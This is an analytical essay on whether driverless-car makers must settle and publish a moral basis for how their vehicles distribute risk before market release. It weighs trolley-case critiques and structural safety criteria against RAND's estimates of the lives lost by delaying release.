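# Must driverless cars wait for an agreed ethics? Moral foundations, structural safety criteria and the decision to release

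## What has to be decided before a driverless car is sold

A driverless car does all the driving within set conditions, with no person responsible for the driving while it runs. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for these conditions, which include the roads, speeds and weather the car was designed for. A robotaxi that runs only in one city and stays off the motorway is still a driverless car. A car that steers itself, however well, is not driverless if its owner has to watch the road.

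Any car puts people at some risk. A human driver decides how much room to give a cyclist or how fast to go past a school, mostly without thinking about it. With a driverless car, a company makes these decisions in advance, in software, for every vehicle in its fleet. Some philosophers and engineers therefore want the company to give a moral justification for how the car distributes risk and harm before it sells the car or offers paid rides in it. Others think a car that meets good safety criteria should be allowed on the road without such a justification, because human drivers will keep killing people in the meantime.

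### How the software selects a manoeuvre

In the textbook design, a driverless car repeats the same steps many times a second. A perception program uses data from cameras, radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to list the objects around the car with their type, position and speed. A prediction program then estimates where each object may go in the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. A planning program generates candidate manoeuvres and rejects any that break a hard limit, such as staying on the road. It scores the rest by adding up penalties for the chance of a collision, lost time, hard braking and so on, and the car carries out the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

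Suppose such a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street. The street has 200 metres left to run, the cyclist is doing 15 km/h and the car could do 30. It can stay behind, which costs its passenger 24 seconds. It can squeeze past within its lane, close to the cyclist's elbow. Or it can swing wide over the centre line, which is better for the cyclist and worse for the passenger and anyone coming the other way. A very simple planner might compute

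cost = a × (risk to the cyclist) + b × (risk to the passenger and oncoming traffic) + c × (delay in seconds).

The table shows how this works for three choices of the weights a, b and c. The risks are illustrative and are given in expected injuries per ten million such encounters.

| Manoeuvre | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger and oncoming traffic | Delay (s) | Cost with a=1, b=1, c=0.5 | Cost with a=1, b=1, c=0.1 | Cost with a=1, b=2, c=0.5 |
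| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 24 | 14 | **4.4** | 15 |
| Pass close | 10 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 11.2 | **13** |
| Pass wide | 3 | 5 | 4 | **10** | 8.4 | 15 |

The street, sensor data and predictions are the same in all three cases, but each set of weights yields a different manoeuvre. When c, the weight on delay, is 0.5, the car passes wide, and when c is 0.1, it waits. If c stays at 0.5 but the risk to the passenger and oncoming traffic counts double, the car passes close to the cyclist. The weights also imply how much delay is equivalent to one injury, which anyone can work out. At c = 0.5, one injury counts for as much as 20 million seconds of delay, or about 230 days of passengers' time. At c = 0.1, it counts for a little over three years. The engineers have to give delay some weight, because otherwise the safest manoeuvre would usually be to stay parked.

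Real planners are far more complicated than this, and some newer systems have no list of weights to inspect. In an "end-to-end" system, a single neural network trained on driving data turns sensor readings more or less directly into steering and braking. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as black boxes that fail unpredictably, sometimes in routine driving. The car still makes a trade between cyclist and passenger, but engineers have to measure it from the car's behavior, and nobody may have consciously chosen it.

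Some would not describe overtaking a cyclist as a trade-off. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that in normal driving a car can satisfy everybody's claim to safety at once, and they treat a lower speed past cyclists as one more safety constraint. That is a fair description of a single encounter, because almost certainly nobody gets hurt whichever manoeuvre the car makes. It is less convincing for a fleet, because on the figures above, over ten million encounters, passing close injures ten cyclists and passing wide injures three.

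None of this requires the car to have morals. Evans and colleagues state plainly that machines cannot make ethical decisions. To show what ethical problem remains, they imagine a coffee machine whose program gives free coffee always to young men and never to old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but people would still call the result discriminatory and want someone to change the program.

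### Trolley cases and unavoidable collisions

Public discussion of driverless cars has mostly been about a more dramatic kind of choice, the trolley case. This is a thought experiment in which someone must choose between two groups of victims and knows for certain what will happen to each. In the original, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto another where there is one. In the driverless version, the brakes have failed, and the car can either hit several pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger.

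Real cars do not meet situations like that in so pure a form, because a planner has only probabilities to go on and may have misclassified the objects. But they can meet an unavoidable collision, where every action open to the car leads to a crash. Say a child runs out from between parked cars eight metres ahead, with more parked cars on one side and an oncoming motorcyclist on the other. A car doing 50 km/h that responds in a fifth of a second and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 15 metres to stop. It will hit the child at nearly 40 km/h unless it swerves into the parked cars or the motorcyclist. Here the software does endanger one person instead of another, and Evans and colleagues agree that ordinary safety constraints no longer determine what the car should do once a collision forces a trade-off between the passenger's safety and that of other people.

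At 30 km/h, though, the same car needs only about six metres and stops in time. Whether the collision was avoidable depended on how fast the car was passing the parked cars a few seconds earlier. That speed came from the same everyday trade-off between risk and time that determined how much room the car gave the cyclist. So a maker can have a rule for the crash without having examined the more important choice of speed.

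### What a "moral basis" could mean

People who ask for a moral basis for driverless cars do not all want the same thing, and much of the dispute depends on what they want.

The most ambitious demand is for a full ethical theory. A utilitarian maker would set every weight in the planner to minimise total harm, whoever suffers it. A Kantian maker would start from duties owed to each person, and would rule out some ways of using one person to save others even when that would reduce total harm. Either way, one set of principles would determine both how much space the car gives a cyclist and how it behaves in a crash. Evans and colleagues reject the idea of putting such moral reasoning into the machine. They argue that a computer cannot calculate a value such as dignity, because dignity depends on history, upbringing and context that never appear in the data. This is a good objection to a car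 that reasons morally, but a weaker one to a company whose staff do the reasoning and write the results into the code.

A more modest demand is for a rule for the rare case in which someone will be hurt whatever the car does. Evans and colleagues mention one candidate, which is that the car should always favour the most vulnerable road user in an unavoidable collision. Utilitarians and Kantians could both accept such a rule for their own reasons, which makes it much easier to agree on than a theory. But it covers very little driving, and has no bearing on how closely to pass a cyclist when no crash is imminent.

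Public justification of risk trade-offs would require the company to publish how its cars balance the safety of passengers against that of people outside, and safety against time, with reasons that outsiders could examine and contest. In the example above, it would have to disclose and defend the 230 days, but would not need to derive the figure from any theory. This would still be a real change from current practice. Liu and colleagues note that the public cannot see most of the detail of how companies test their cars' behaviour, let alone how the companies weigh one person's risk against another's.

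Requiring the right ethical theory before driverless cars are sold would delay them far longer than requiring a public justification. Philosophers have argued over ethical theories for centuries without settling on one, so the first requirement might postpone the cars indefinitely. A company could plausibly write a justification while it was still testing. The objection that people will die during the delay is therefore strong against requiring a theory, but rather weak against requiring a justification.

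### Safety criteria without an ethical theory

The main alternative to a moral basis is a set of structural safety criteria. These are conditions for release that cover a car's design, driving behaviour, crash record and accountable operation without relying on an ethical theory. A design criterion might require that the brakes still work after the main computer fails. A behaviour criterion might require the car to slow in time when another vehicle cuts in. A regulator might compare the fleet's crash record with a human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Accountable operation means, among other things, that an identifiable company reports the cars' crashes and answers for them.

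Liu and colleagues offer a worked-out example for driving behaviour. They define behavioural safety as "the absence of unreasonable risk" from the way a car responds to and interacts with traffic, and they propose that an independent tester assess it in two parts. The first resembles a human driving test, with set scenarios of increasing difficulty. The second runs the car's software in simulated traffic to estimate how often it would crash. The tester does not need to know how the car works internally. The definition does not require a choice between utilitarian and Kantian ethics, although people can still disagree about which risks are "unreasonable".

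Evans and colleagues use a similar term, structural ethics, in a narrower sense. It covers norms on how people design a system and who answers for it, such as transparency and accountability. Their tactical ethics covers what the machine should do when people's claims to safety conflict. A maximum crash rate is therefore a structural safety criterion in the sense used here, but it is not part of what Evans and colleagues call structural ethics.

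### Testing and market release

The dispute is about market release, which means offering driverless cars or rides to the public. It is not about testing with safety drivers, who can still take over. Companies move from testing to release in stages. *Driverless taxis in Los Angeles* (2026), a page from Robocab Radar, a website that tracks these services, lists the stages as testing, driverless tests, rides for staff and invited guests, public rides with an operator on board, free driverless rides, and paid driverless rides. Market release begins when members of the public ride with no operator. Passengers in London can ride in an Uber robotaxi, but this is not yet release because the car has a human driver ready, as the title of CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* indicates. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, by contrast, anyone with the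 app has been able to hail a car with no driver since 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The companies running these services sell rides rather than cars, so "sold" in this debate mostly refers to the sale of a single ride.

By late 2026, companies had already released driverless cars in parts of the United States, China and the Gulf. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities by one count (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) and 13 operating areas by another (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), though the difference may only reflect how metropolitan regions are divided. By September it had reported more than 20 million completed trips (Popa 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). In California alone it gave about 1.53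 million driverless rides that month, or some 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla runs robotaxis without a safety monitor in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to a Chinese report on its Fort Worth launch (IT之家 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*), and Amazon's Zoox operates in Las Vegas. The Chinese company Baidu had extended its Apollo Go service to 30 cities by October, according to a report on its quarterly results (杨 2026, *百度Q3财报*). That total seems to include places where it is only testing, but Apollo Go does run driverless cars commercially in Dubai. Elsewhere, release is pending. London requires three approvals, and no operator had obtained any of them by late August (Popa 2026). In Germany, Waymo planned to begin with specialist drivers at the wheel (AFP 2026, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch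 in Germany*).

Release can also be partly reversed. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and Paoletto reports that the company then restricted its freeway driving in other markets. The cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, so the regulator had in effect shrunk their operational design domain.

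### Four positions

Four views on what must come before release have serious defenders. The most demanding is that a company must first settle and state a moral basis, because its fleet will impose risks on people who never agreed to them. A second is that companies should release the cars as soon as the evidence shows that they cause less harm than human drivers would, because each year of delay leads to more deaths. A third is that traffic law and the duty of care (the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others) already establish what a maker's cars must do. The fourth, held by Evans and colleagues, is that structural criteria suffice for normal driving, but makers must add explicit rules for cases in which the car cannot keep everyone safe.

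## The case for settling a moral basis first

The philosopher Patrick Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, begins by imagining a driverless car that can swerve left and kill an eight-year-old girl, or swerve right and kill an 80-year-old woman. If it does neither, both die. Many people would spare the girl because she has most of her life ahead of her. But the code of the IEEE, a large association of engineers, commits its members not to discriminate by age. Lin also doubts that German law, which protects life and dignity under the constitution, could let a company build a car that discriminates in this way.

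A company that programs its software to pick a victim at random has still adopted a rule about who lives, and it needs a reason for that rule. Random choice would discriminate against nobody, but Lin finds it troubling because it means "choosing between lives without any deliberation at all" when there may be reasons, however distasteful, to prefer one outcome. A decent reply is that a coin toss gives the girl and the old woman equal chances, but that reply is itself a moral defence of the coin toss.

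Lin rejects the common reply from engineers that a good car will avoid crashes altogether, arguing that "crash-avoidance is not enough". Hard braking on a wet road, or in front of a tailgating lorry, can be more dangerous than steering round the obstacle, and a pedestrian can step out too close for any car to stop in time. Handing control back to a person does not solve the problem. Some simulator experiments suggest that a distracted driver needs up to 40 seconds to grasp what is going on, and a robotaxi has no driver. The car therefore also needs a way to crash with the least harm.

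Rules for minimising harm in a crash raise questions of fairness. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one wears a helmet. It will probably do less damage by hitting the rider with the helmet. But a fleet programmed to do so would penalise riders for protecting themselves and give them a reason to ride without a helmet.

### Risk in ordinary driving

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, reaches a similar conclusion in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), but his argument does not depend on a crash. He points out that a car at 100 km/h takes about three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry eight. Nobody can reliably predict what everyone nearby will do in that time, so driving at any useful speed carries some risk. The software must determine how much risk to accept and who bears it, for instance when the car crosses the centre line to give a cyclist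 more room. Goodall calls these decisions ethical because they transfer risk from one person to another.

This is a better starting point than the girl and the grandmother, because nobody can dismiss it as far-fetched. It applies to every trip.

For the crash itself, Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, uses a car on a two-lane bridge. An oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which means a severe crash for it alone. It can hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works only if the bus corrects itself and otherwise ends in a severe crash for both. A simple program would give each path X the score

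f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

and take the path with the lowest. Here x stands for each possible outcome, P(x | X) for its probability if the car takes that path, and s(x) for its severity. Estimating the probabilities is the harder technical problem. Setting the severities is the harder moral one, because it requires a common scale for death, injury and damaged property.

Suppose a severe crash counts 10 for each vehicle in it and a moderate one 4, and the bus fails to correct itself nine times in ten. Driving off the bridge then scores 10, the head-on collision 8 and squeezing past 18, so the car, which picks the lowest score, hits the bus. If the programmer counts harm aboard the bus double because it carries more people, the scores become 10, 12 and 27, and the car drives off the bridge with its passenger. A human driver would react on the spot, but the programmer made this choice "ahead of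 time", as Goodall puts it, possibly years earlier.

### Two proposals

Goodall proposes introducing ethical crash behaviour in three phases. In the first, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists agree on a short public list of rules. His examples are that injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and the car should give priority to protecting vulnerable road users. A safety metric would decide between outcomes that the rules rank equally, and might start from the value-of-life estimates doctors use to allocate transplants. If the rules conflict or don't determine what to do, the car brakes and takes evasive action.

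In the second phase, engineers train a neural network on simulated and recorded crashes and near-crashes. People score the possible responses as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash. The network must still obey the rules from the first phase. The third phase would translate the network's workings into rules in ordinary language, so that investigators could find out why a car did something terrible and engineers could correct it.

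The short list of rules leaves some conflicts unresolved. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a car carrying five passengers, with a heavy truck heading straight for it. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. Swerving would minimise deaths but break the rule to protect the vulnerable. Under Goodall's scheme, the car would fall back on braking and evading, which leaves open whether it may evade onto the pavement.

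Still, his proposal does not require cars to stay off the road until machines can explain their decisions. He thought the first phase was feasible with the technology of 2014 and wanted the other two to follow as the technology allowed.

In *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022) ask what a car should do in a crash it cannot avoid and who should answer for the result. They write that a practical solution "should be a priority before the broad commercialization" of such cars. They reject both a purely utilitarian and a purely duty-based program. Other drivers could exploit a strictly utilitarian car, for example by blocking both lanes of a bridge, knowing that it would drive off the bridge to spare them. A car that always protected its passengers would endanger everyone else, and towns might refuse to allow it.

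They would divide the decision among states, makers and buyers. States would set general rules, which international bodies would harmonise across regions such as Europe. Each maker would develop several policies within those rules and submit every new model to an independent ethics committee. Buyers would choose among the policies after an interactive test, perhaps in virtual reality, and pay a higher insurance premium for a slightly selfish one. Because cars would follow different policies, nobody could tell from outside which car would give way.

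The scheme suits cars that people own. Someone who hails a robotaxi doesn't choose a policy or take a test, so the third level doesn't apply, and the company and the regulator make the decision. Arfini and colleagues acknowledge in a note that commercial fleets need a separate analysis. They also want authorities to monitor the cars after sale, much as is done with medicines, which suggests they expect some of the answers to come only then.

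### The argument in steps

None of these writers numbers the premises, but their arguments fit together roughly like this:

1. Driverless cars will put people at risk even when every part works, and some of them will crash.
2. The software divides that risk among passengers, pedestrians and others. Braking every time, choosing at random and leaving a situation unprogrammed are also ways of dividing it.
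3. Measurement alone cannot show which division is right. Somebody has to make a value judgement.
4. The people who make that judgement do so in advance, with time to think and for a whole fleet, so they lack the excuse of a driver who reacts by reflex.
5. People who deliberately impose a risk on others owe them a justification beforehand.
6. At market release a company begins to impose this risk on the general public.
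7. So a company should settle and state a moral basis before market release.

Lin relies heavily on the claim about reflex and defends it with two examples. In the first, a driver startled by a small animal swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family. The driver will probably not be prosecuted, because there was no forethought or malice, but the programmer does not have "the sanctuary of reasonable instincts". In the second, a driverless car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it, and its sensors detect a pickup truck about to hit it from behind. The car turns right to get out of the way, as programmed, and spares its passenger whiplash, but the truck continues through the junction and kills two of the children. Lin writes that one could construe this as premeditated homicide if the programmer foresaw it, and as gross negligence if not.

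That is too harsh, because it leaves out a third possibility. The programmer may have foreseen that avoiding rear-end collisions would occasionally hurt someone else, had good evidence that it would prevent far more injuries, and taken reasonable care over the cases where it would do harm. Airbags have killed people, and hardly anyone calls their designers murderers. But this programmer escapes blame because she has a justification, so the example still supports Lin's main point.

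The duty to justify a risk beforehand is less explicit in these writings. It is clearest in another of Lin's cases, in which a car on a cliff road meets a school bus. If each of the 30 people has a one-in-three chance of dying in the collision, it will kill ten on average, whereas driving off the cliff kills only the car's passenger. Lin accepts that driving off the cliff may be the right choice, but objects that the passenger never agreed to it or even knew it was possible. He calls the sacrifice "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not". A passenger could at least read the terms of service and choose not to ride. A pedestrian has no such choice, so the duty is stronger towards people outside the car.

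Taken strictly, though, that duty arises before market release. In 2018 a car that Uber was still testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes her death as the first of its kind. Release is an important threshold because it exposes many more people to risk and removes the safety driver, but companies already put the public at risk during testing.

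### Are trolley cases beside the point?

Critics have mostly objected to the examples philosophers use, such as runaway trams and grandmothers facing death. If these examples have no bearing on real driving, perhaps the industry can ignore the philosophers who worry about them. Keeling (2019) replies to four objections of this sort in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*.

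The most common objection is that such cases will not happen. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues more specifically that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, while a car too fast to avoid it will hardly have enough control left to choose. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, goes further and argues from vehicle dynamics that the best response in all such cases is the car's best emergency stop. If that is right, makers have a simple rule for the rare crash. Lin's examples of a wet road and a tailgating lorry are reasons to doubt that it holds everywhere. The rule also cannot determine how fast the car should have been going beforehand.

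Keeling argues that trolley cases would be relevant even if no car ever met one. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No real gas fits that description, yet the law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. A trolley case likewise simplifies a situation so that we can see which features matter morally.

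He uses this against a group of researchers who had called avoiding harm the main safety goal for any driver, human or machine. If harm were all that mattered, a surgeon should kill one patient and use the organs to save five, which almost everybody rejects. In his driving version, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could kill him and save the crowd by accelerating into him, or it could brake and let him skid into the crowd. Braking seems permissible, although it leads to more deaths. So it appears to matter whether the car does the harm or allows it.

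The comparison with gases works only up to a point. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal one, and they know roughly when the law breaks down, but nobody can measure how far a moral verdict shifts between a simplified example and a real street. Keeling has to presume that a feature which matters in the example also matters on the street until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. That presumption is fair for rejecting crude theories such as "only harm counts", but it is a less secure basis for choosing the weights in a planner.

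The objection that real driving differs morally from trolley cases comes mainly from Nyholm and Smids, who find three differences. First, in a trolley case one person decides in a split second from a few stipulated facts, whereas groups of people plan a car's responses long in advance and can consider many features of traffic. Second, trolley cases set aside legal and moral responsibility. Third, the outcomes in trolley cases are stipulated, while anyone programming a car has only probabilities, which Nyholm and Smids think requires a categorically different kind of reasoning.

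Keeling answers the point about uncertainty with standard decision theory. Let ω₁ to ωₙ be the ways the world might be, for instance with the pedestrian stepping out or staying put. The car has a degree of belief cr(ωᵢ) in each. An action leads to an outcome xᵢ in each of these worlds, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of that outcome. The best-known rule is to take the action with the highest value of

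Σ cr(ωᵢ) u(xᵢ).

This is Goodall's formula, except that it maximises moral value instead of minimising severity. Uncertainty enters through cr. Trolley cases are meant to show whether u should depend only on harm or also on things like fairness and responsibility. Keeling argues that this question is the same whether or not the outcome is certain.

One cannot calculate expected value without deciding what is valuable. But some of the distinctions that trolley cases bring out are hard to apply to small risks. A car that passes a cyclist too closely adds a tiny probability of injury, and does the same to the next cyclist and the one after that. This is neither killing nor letting die. People who are certain that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save others can be quite unsure what that implies about giving a cyclist a few more centimetres of clearance.

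Responsibility is the more serious omission. Nyholm notes that questions of blame arose at once after every well-known crash. Google accepted part of the responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, and Uber offered Herzberg's family a financial settlement. He also reports an argument by the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm that it may be fair for someone who caused the danger by driving recklessly to bear more of the risk. Traffic often involves such a person, whereas the people on the tracks in the usual trolley cases are equally innocent. Keeling accepts that trolley cases leave such things out, but replies that the considerations they do include still matter. That is true, but it does not help a company decide how much weight to give each consideration.

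Nyholm and Smids still see a need for a moral basis. They hold that a car with no set response to unavoidable collisions has "an unacceptable omission" in its readiness for traffic, and that leaving the response unprogrammed means knowingly giving up a responsibility to control what happens on the road. Nyholm later came to view the trolley comparison slightly more favourably. He now recommends using it alongside legal reasoning and other methods, since even working out where it fails helps to identify what matters in real crashes.

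### How a car plans and learns

Another objection is that driverless cars cannot deliberate in the way trolley cases suggest. Some philosophers have written crash algorithms that take a list of possible victims and their chances of survival and return the permitted action. Keeling concedes that the objection defeats these algorithms. A car will not have exact information about how many people are involved or how likely each is to survive, and explicit rules of this kind fit badly with neural networks.

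Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, explains what cars are likely to do instead. She takes as her model the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard piece of mathematics for planning with incomplete information. At any moment the world is in some state that the car cannot fully observe. The car's software keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. The car acts, takes new sensor readings, updates the belief and acts again. A policy assigns an action to every belief, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

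r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The number γ lies slightly below one, so that later rewards count for less.

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van that may be hiding a child. Slowing down delays the car by a second or two, but it gives the sensors time to see round the van and leaves the car able to stop if a child runs out. Slowing down can therefore score better over the whole sequence, even if a child is unlikely to be there. A trolley case starts after all these earlier decisions, when only bad options remain.

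Training is a further difficulty. To teach a learning system the right response to a trolley case, engineers would have to put it through hundreds or thousands of variants and mark the correct answer in each. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University let a small drone crash 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. Even in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, the engineers would need to know the correct answer first. Roff points out that philosophers have not agreed on one, and she concludes that the trolley problem is a red herring.

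Roff still sees moral choices in the engineering. Somebody has to define the rewards and decide what happens when two objectives conflict, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable, and she wants those choices to be transparent. Lin makes a very similar claim, that engineers have to stipulate the values in a cost function because they cannot discover them. Newer cars that run on a single neural network may not contain an explicit POMDP, but their makers still choose the training data and what counts as success.

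Keeling's own reply borrows a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing actions. A utilitarian can believe that only total welfare matters and still advise people to be grateful and kind instead of calculating, because that produces more welfare. In the same way, trolley cases might show designers what matters without supplying any code. Keeling's example is a principle of Kamm's that can permit diverting a trolley from five people towards one, but not pushing a man in front of it to stop it. In the second case, his death is a means of saving the five. Engineers and philosophers could bear such a principle in mind throughout the design without programming it as a rule.

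Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, show why the gap between principle and code can be wide. They argue that enthusiasts for trolley cases are wrong to think that a verdict about such a case carries over to a car in a similar-looking crash. They also reject most sceptics' objection that trolley cases leave out uncertainty and liability, because one can easily write a case in which the switch works 80 per cent of the time or the bystander may go to prison.

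In their argument, two programmers disagree about training data. One wants to include many unavoidable collisions so that the car learns to handle them properly. The other says that these collisions are very rare, and that devoting training to them could make the car worse at everything else and even cause more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a billion kilometres a fleet trained only on ordinary driving kills three people in ordinary traffic and five in one unavoidable collision where it could have killed only one, for a total of eight. A second fleet, with half its training devoted to unavoidable collisions, kills one person in that collision but ten in ordinary traffic, for a total of eleven. Anyone who has learned from the trolley problem to save as many lives as possible should choose the first fleet, even though it does the wrong thing in the unavoidable collision.

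Whether training involves such a trade-off is an engineering question, and a company with enough simulated data might improve both kinds of driving at once. Either way, a maker cannot judge its rule for the rare crash separately from its effect on the rest of the driving. The choice between the two fleets is itself a moral one, as Basl and Behrends emphasise, and makers face it even if they have never considered trolley problems.

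### Who should answer the question

The last objection Keeling considers is that trolley cases address the wrong question. Himmelreich argues that we need a political compromise, because people disagree about moral principles and a car's values need broad acceptance in society. Keeling agrees that acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough. If a majority wanted cars to follow an immoral principle, its immorality would still be a reason against it. He adds that most people already accept moral arguments as part of the case for laws against theft and murder.

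He also argues that a car's values are not simply a function of what everyone happens to prefer, as they would be in social choice theory, a branch of economics. This objection may not apply to Himmelreich, who, according to Nyholm, used "social choice" more loosely to mean public deliberation that ends in principles people can accept from different starting points. On that reading, the two hold similar views, and neither would decide the matter by opinion survey. They disagree about who should settle the moral basis and how. Himmelreich's compromise would itself be a moral basis in the broad sense, because it would justify to the public how cars distribute risk.

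### What has to come before release

The objections are strongest against the idea that philosophers can derive a rule for unavoidable harm from trolley cases and engineers can then install it. Keeling himself gives up using trolley cases this way. The objections do not undermine the claim that makers exercise moral judgement when they set weights, rewards and training data, and critics of trolley cases are among that claim's strongest supporters.

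It also follows that a company cannot put off the judgement until after release, because even a car whose makers never thought about cyclists leaves some particular gap when it passes one. The company could delay letting other people examine that judgement, but Goodall has the best argument for allowing this early. Makers have a commercial reason to favour their own passengers. They could build that preference into a neural network where nobody would see it, and investigators might discover it only from years of crash statistics, after people outside the cars had been hurt.

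Mercedes provides a small example of how earlier scrutiny can work. In 2016 a company representative, Christoph von Hugo, told a reporter that its self-driving cars would put the people inside first. He withdrew the statement after an outcry. According to Nyholm, the company came to prefer leaving such decisions to regulators or other public officials. The car was still a prototype, so the public could object before anyone had been exposed to the policy. The episode also gives other companies a reason to keep quiet, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

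These arguments do not show that a company needs the correct ethical theory before it can sell rides. Lin allows that a dilemma may have many acceptable answers, and he cares most about how well a company can defend the one it picks. He asks the industry to debate and explain its reasoning in advance. That amounts to a public justification of risk trade-offs, which is the least demanding kind of moral basis. A company can also revise both its software and its reasons once the cars are running.

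A company's duty to justify itself to the public does not establish, however, that regulators should keep its cars off the road until it does so, if the cars would save lives in the meantime. Goodall recognised this in 2014 and called it perhaps the strongest argument against his own field of research. He gave three replies. First, the safety benefit was still speculative, since a car would need to drive 1.1 million kilometres without any crash, or 482 million without a fatal one, before anybody could be 99 per cent confident that it was safer than a human driver. Second, the public might reject a frightening new risk even if total deaths fell. Third, total deaths could fall because fewer people died in cars, even as more cyclists were killed.

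The reply about missing evidence applied to the small test fleets of 2014 and needs to be reconsidered now that companies have completed millions of driverless trips. The reply about cyclists does not depend on fleet size, and it supports requiring a company to publish, before release, how its cars treat people outside them and why.

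## The case for releasing cars once they are safer than human drivers

The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or about 100 a day (*Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*, 2026). If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, wider use of them would have saved some of these people. Anyone who wants to delay releasing the cars has to show that the reason for waiting justifies such deaths.

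In *Enough with the Trolley problem, already* (2013), Brad Templeton, a software developer who had worked on Google's driverless car project, imagines lawyers or lawmakers who insist that the cars not be released until the trolley dilemma has a satisfactory answer. If the cars save lives, the lawyers or lawmakers face a trolley problem of their own, because waiting lets people die now in order to be sure of saving the right people in a few rare crashes later. Templeton calls this a "meta-trolley problem".

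Templeton thinks driverless cars raise ethical questions, such as how a car programmed to obey the law should merge when every human driver around it breaks the rules. He expects makers to follow the right of way in the rare crash with a choice of victims. Where the law gives no answer, he expects them to do something cautious and ask lawmakers for guidance, but he doesn't think anyone should wait for it.

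His later essay *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* estimates the risk of delay in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Templeton estimates that a mile of driving creates about 0.1 micromorts worldwide and 0.013 in the United States. He assumes that driverless cars will eventually take over the world's driving and be twice as safe as American drivers, and that starting a year later would delay this takeover by a year. Each year of delay would then add more than half a trillion micromorts, or about half a million deaths, and each day would add about 1,500 deaths. He estimates the risk from all test driving at 100,000 micromorts, or a tenth of one death.

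The testing figure is too low to count as pessimistic, although he presents it that way. Ordinary American drivers would create about 130,000 micromorts over the 10 million test miles he has in mind, and Uber's test car had already killed Elaine Herzberg by the time he wrote. This hardly affects the comparison, because on his figures a hundred times as much risk would still equal only ten minutes of delay.

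The estimate of half a million deaths is much less reliable. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) object to a similar claim, that driverless cars could save 1.25 million lives a year, because it assumes that roads and drivers everywhere resemble those in the few countries where companies develop the cars. They add that cars that rely on visible road markings struggle in construction zones. Waymo's cars were still driving into construction zones in 2026.

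### RAND's model of early and late release

A more careful estimate covers only the United States. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared allowing driverless cars on sale once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

Users of Kalra and Groves's model must supply assumptions about how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when driverless cars arrive and how quickly they spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded. The model then calculates road deaths for each year with and without driverless cars, and the difference is the number of lives saved. Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations of assumptions. In the short term, releasing the cars once they were 10 per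 cent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting did in nearly every combination, and in the long term it did so in all of them.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a summary for the public, describes two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than people go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and cover 80 per cent of US miles by 2060. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfection and sales begin only in 2040. The cars spread faster, covering 80 per cent of miles within 30 years instead of 40, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070. The stricter policy therefore saves 520,000 fewer lives, or 26,000 fewer for each year of delay.

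Part of that gap comes from the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads, where a large fleet meets more unusual situations than a few test vehicles. Companies also train and test their software in simulated traffic, so a delay in sales might slow progress less than Kalra and Groves assumed.

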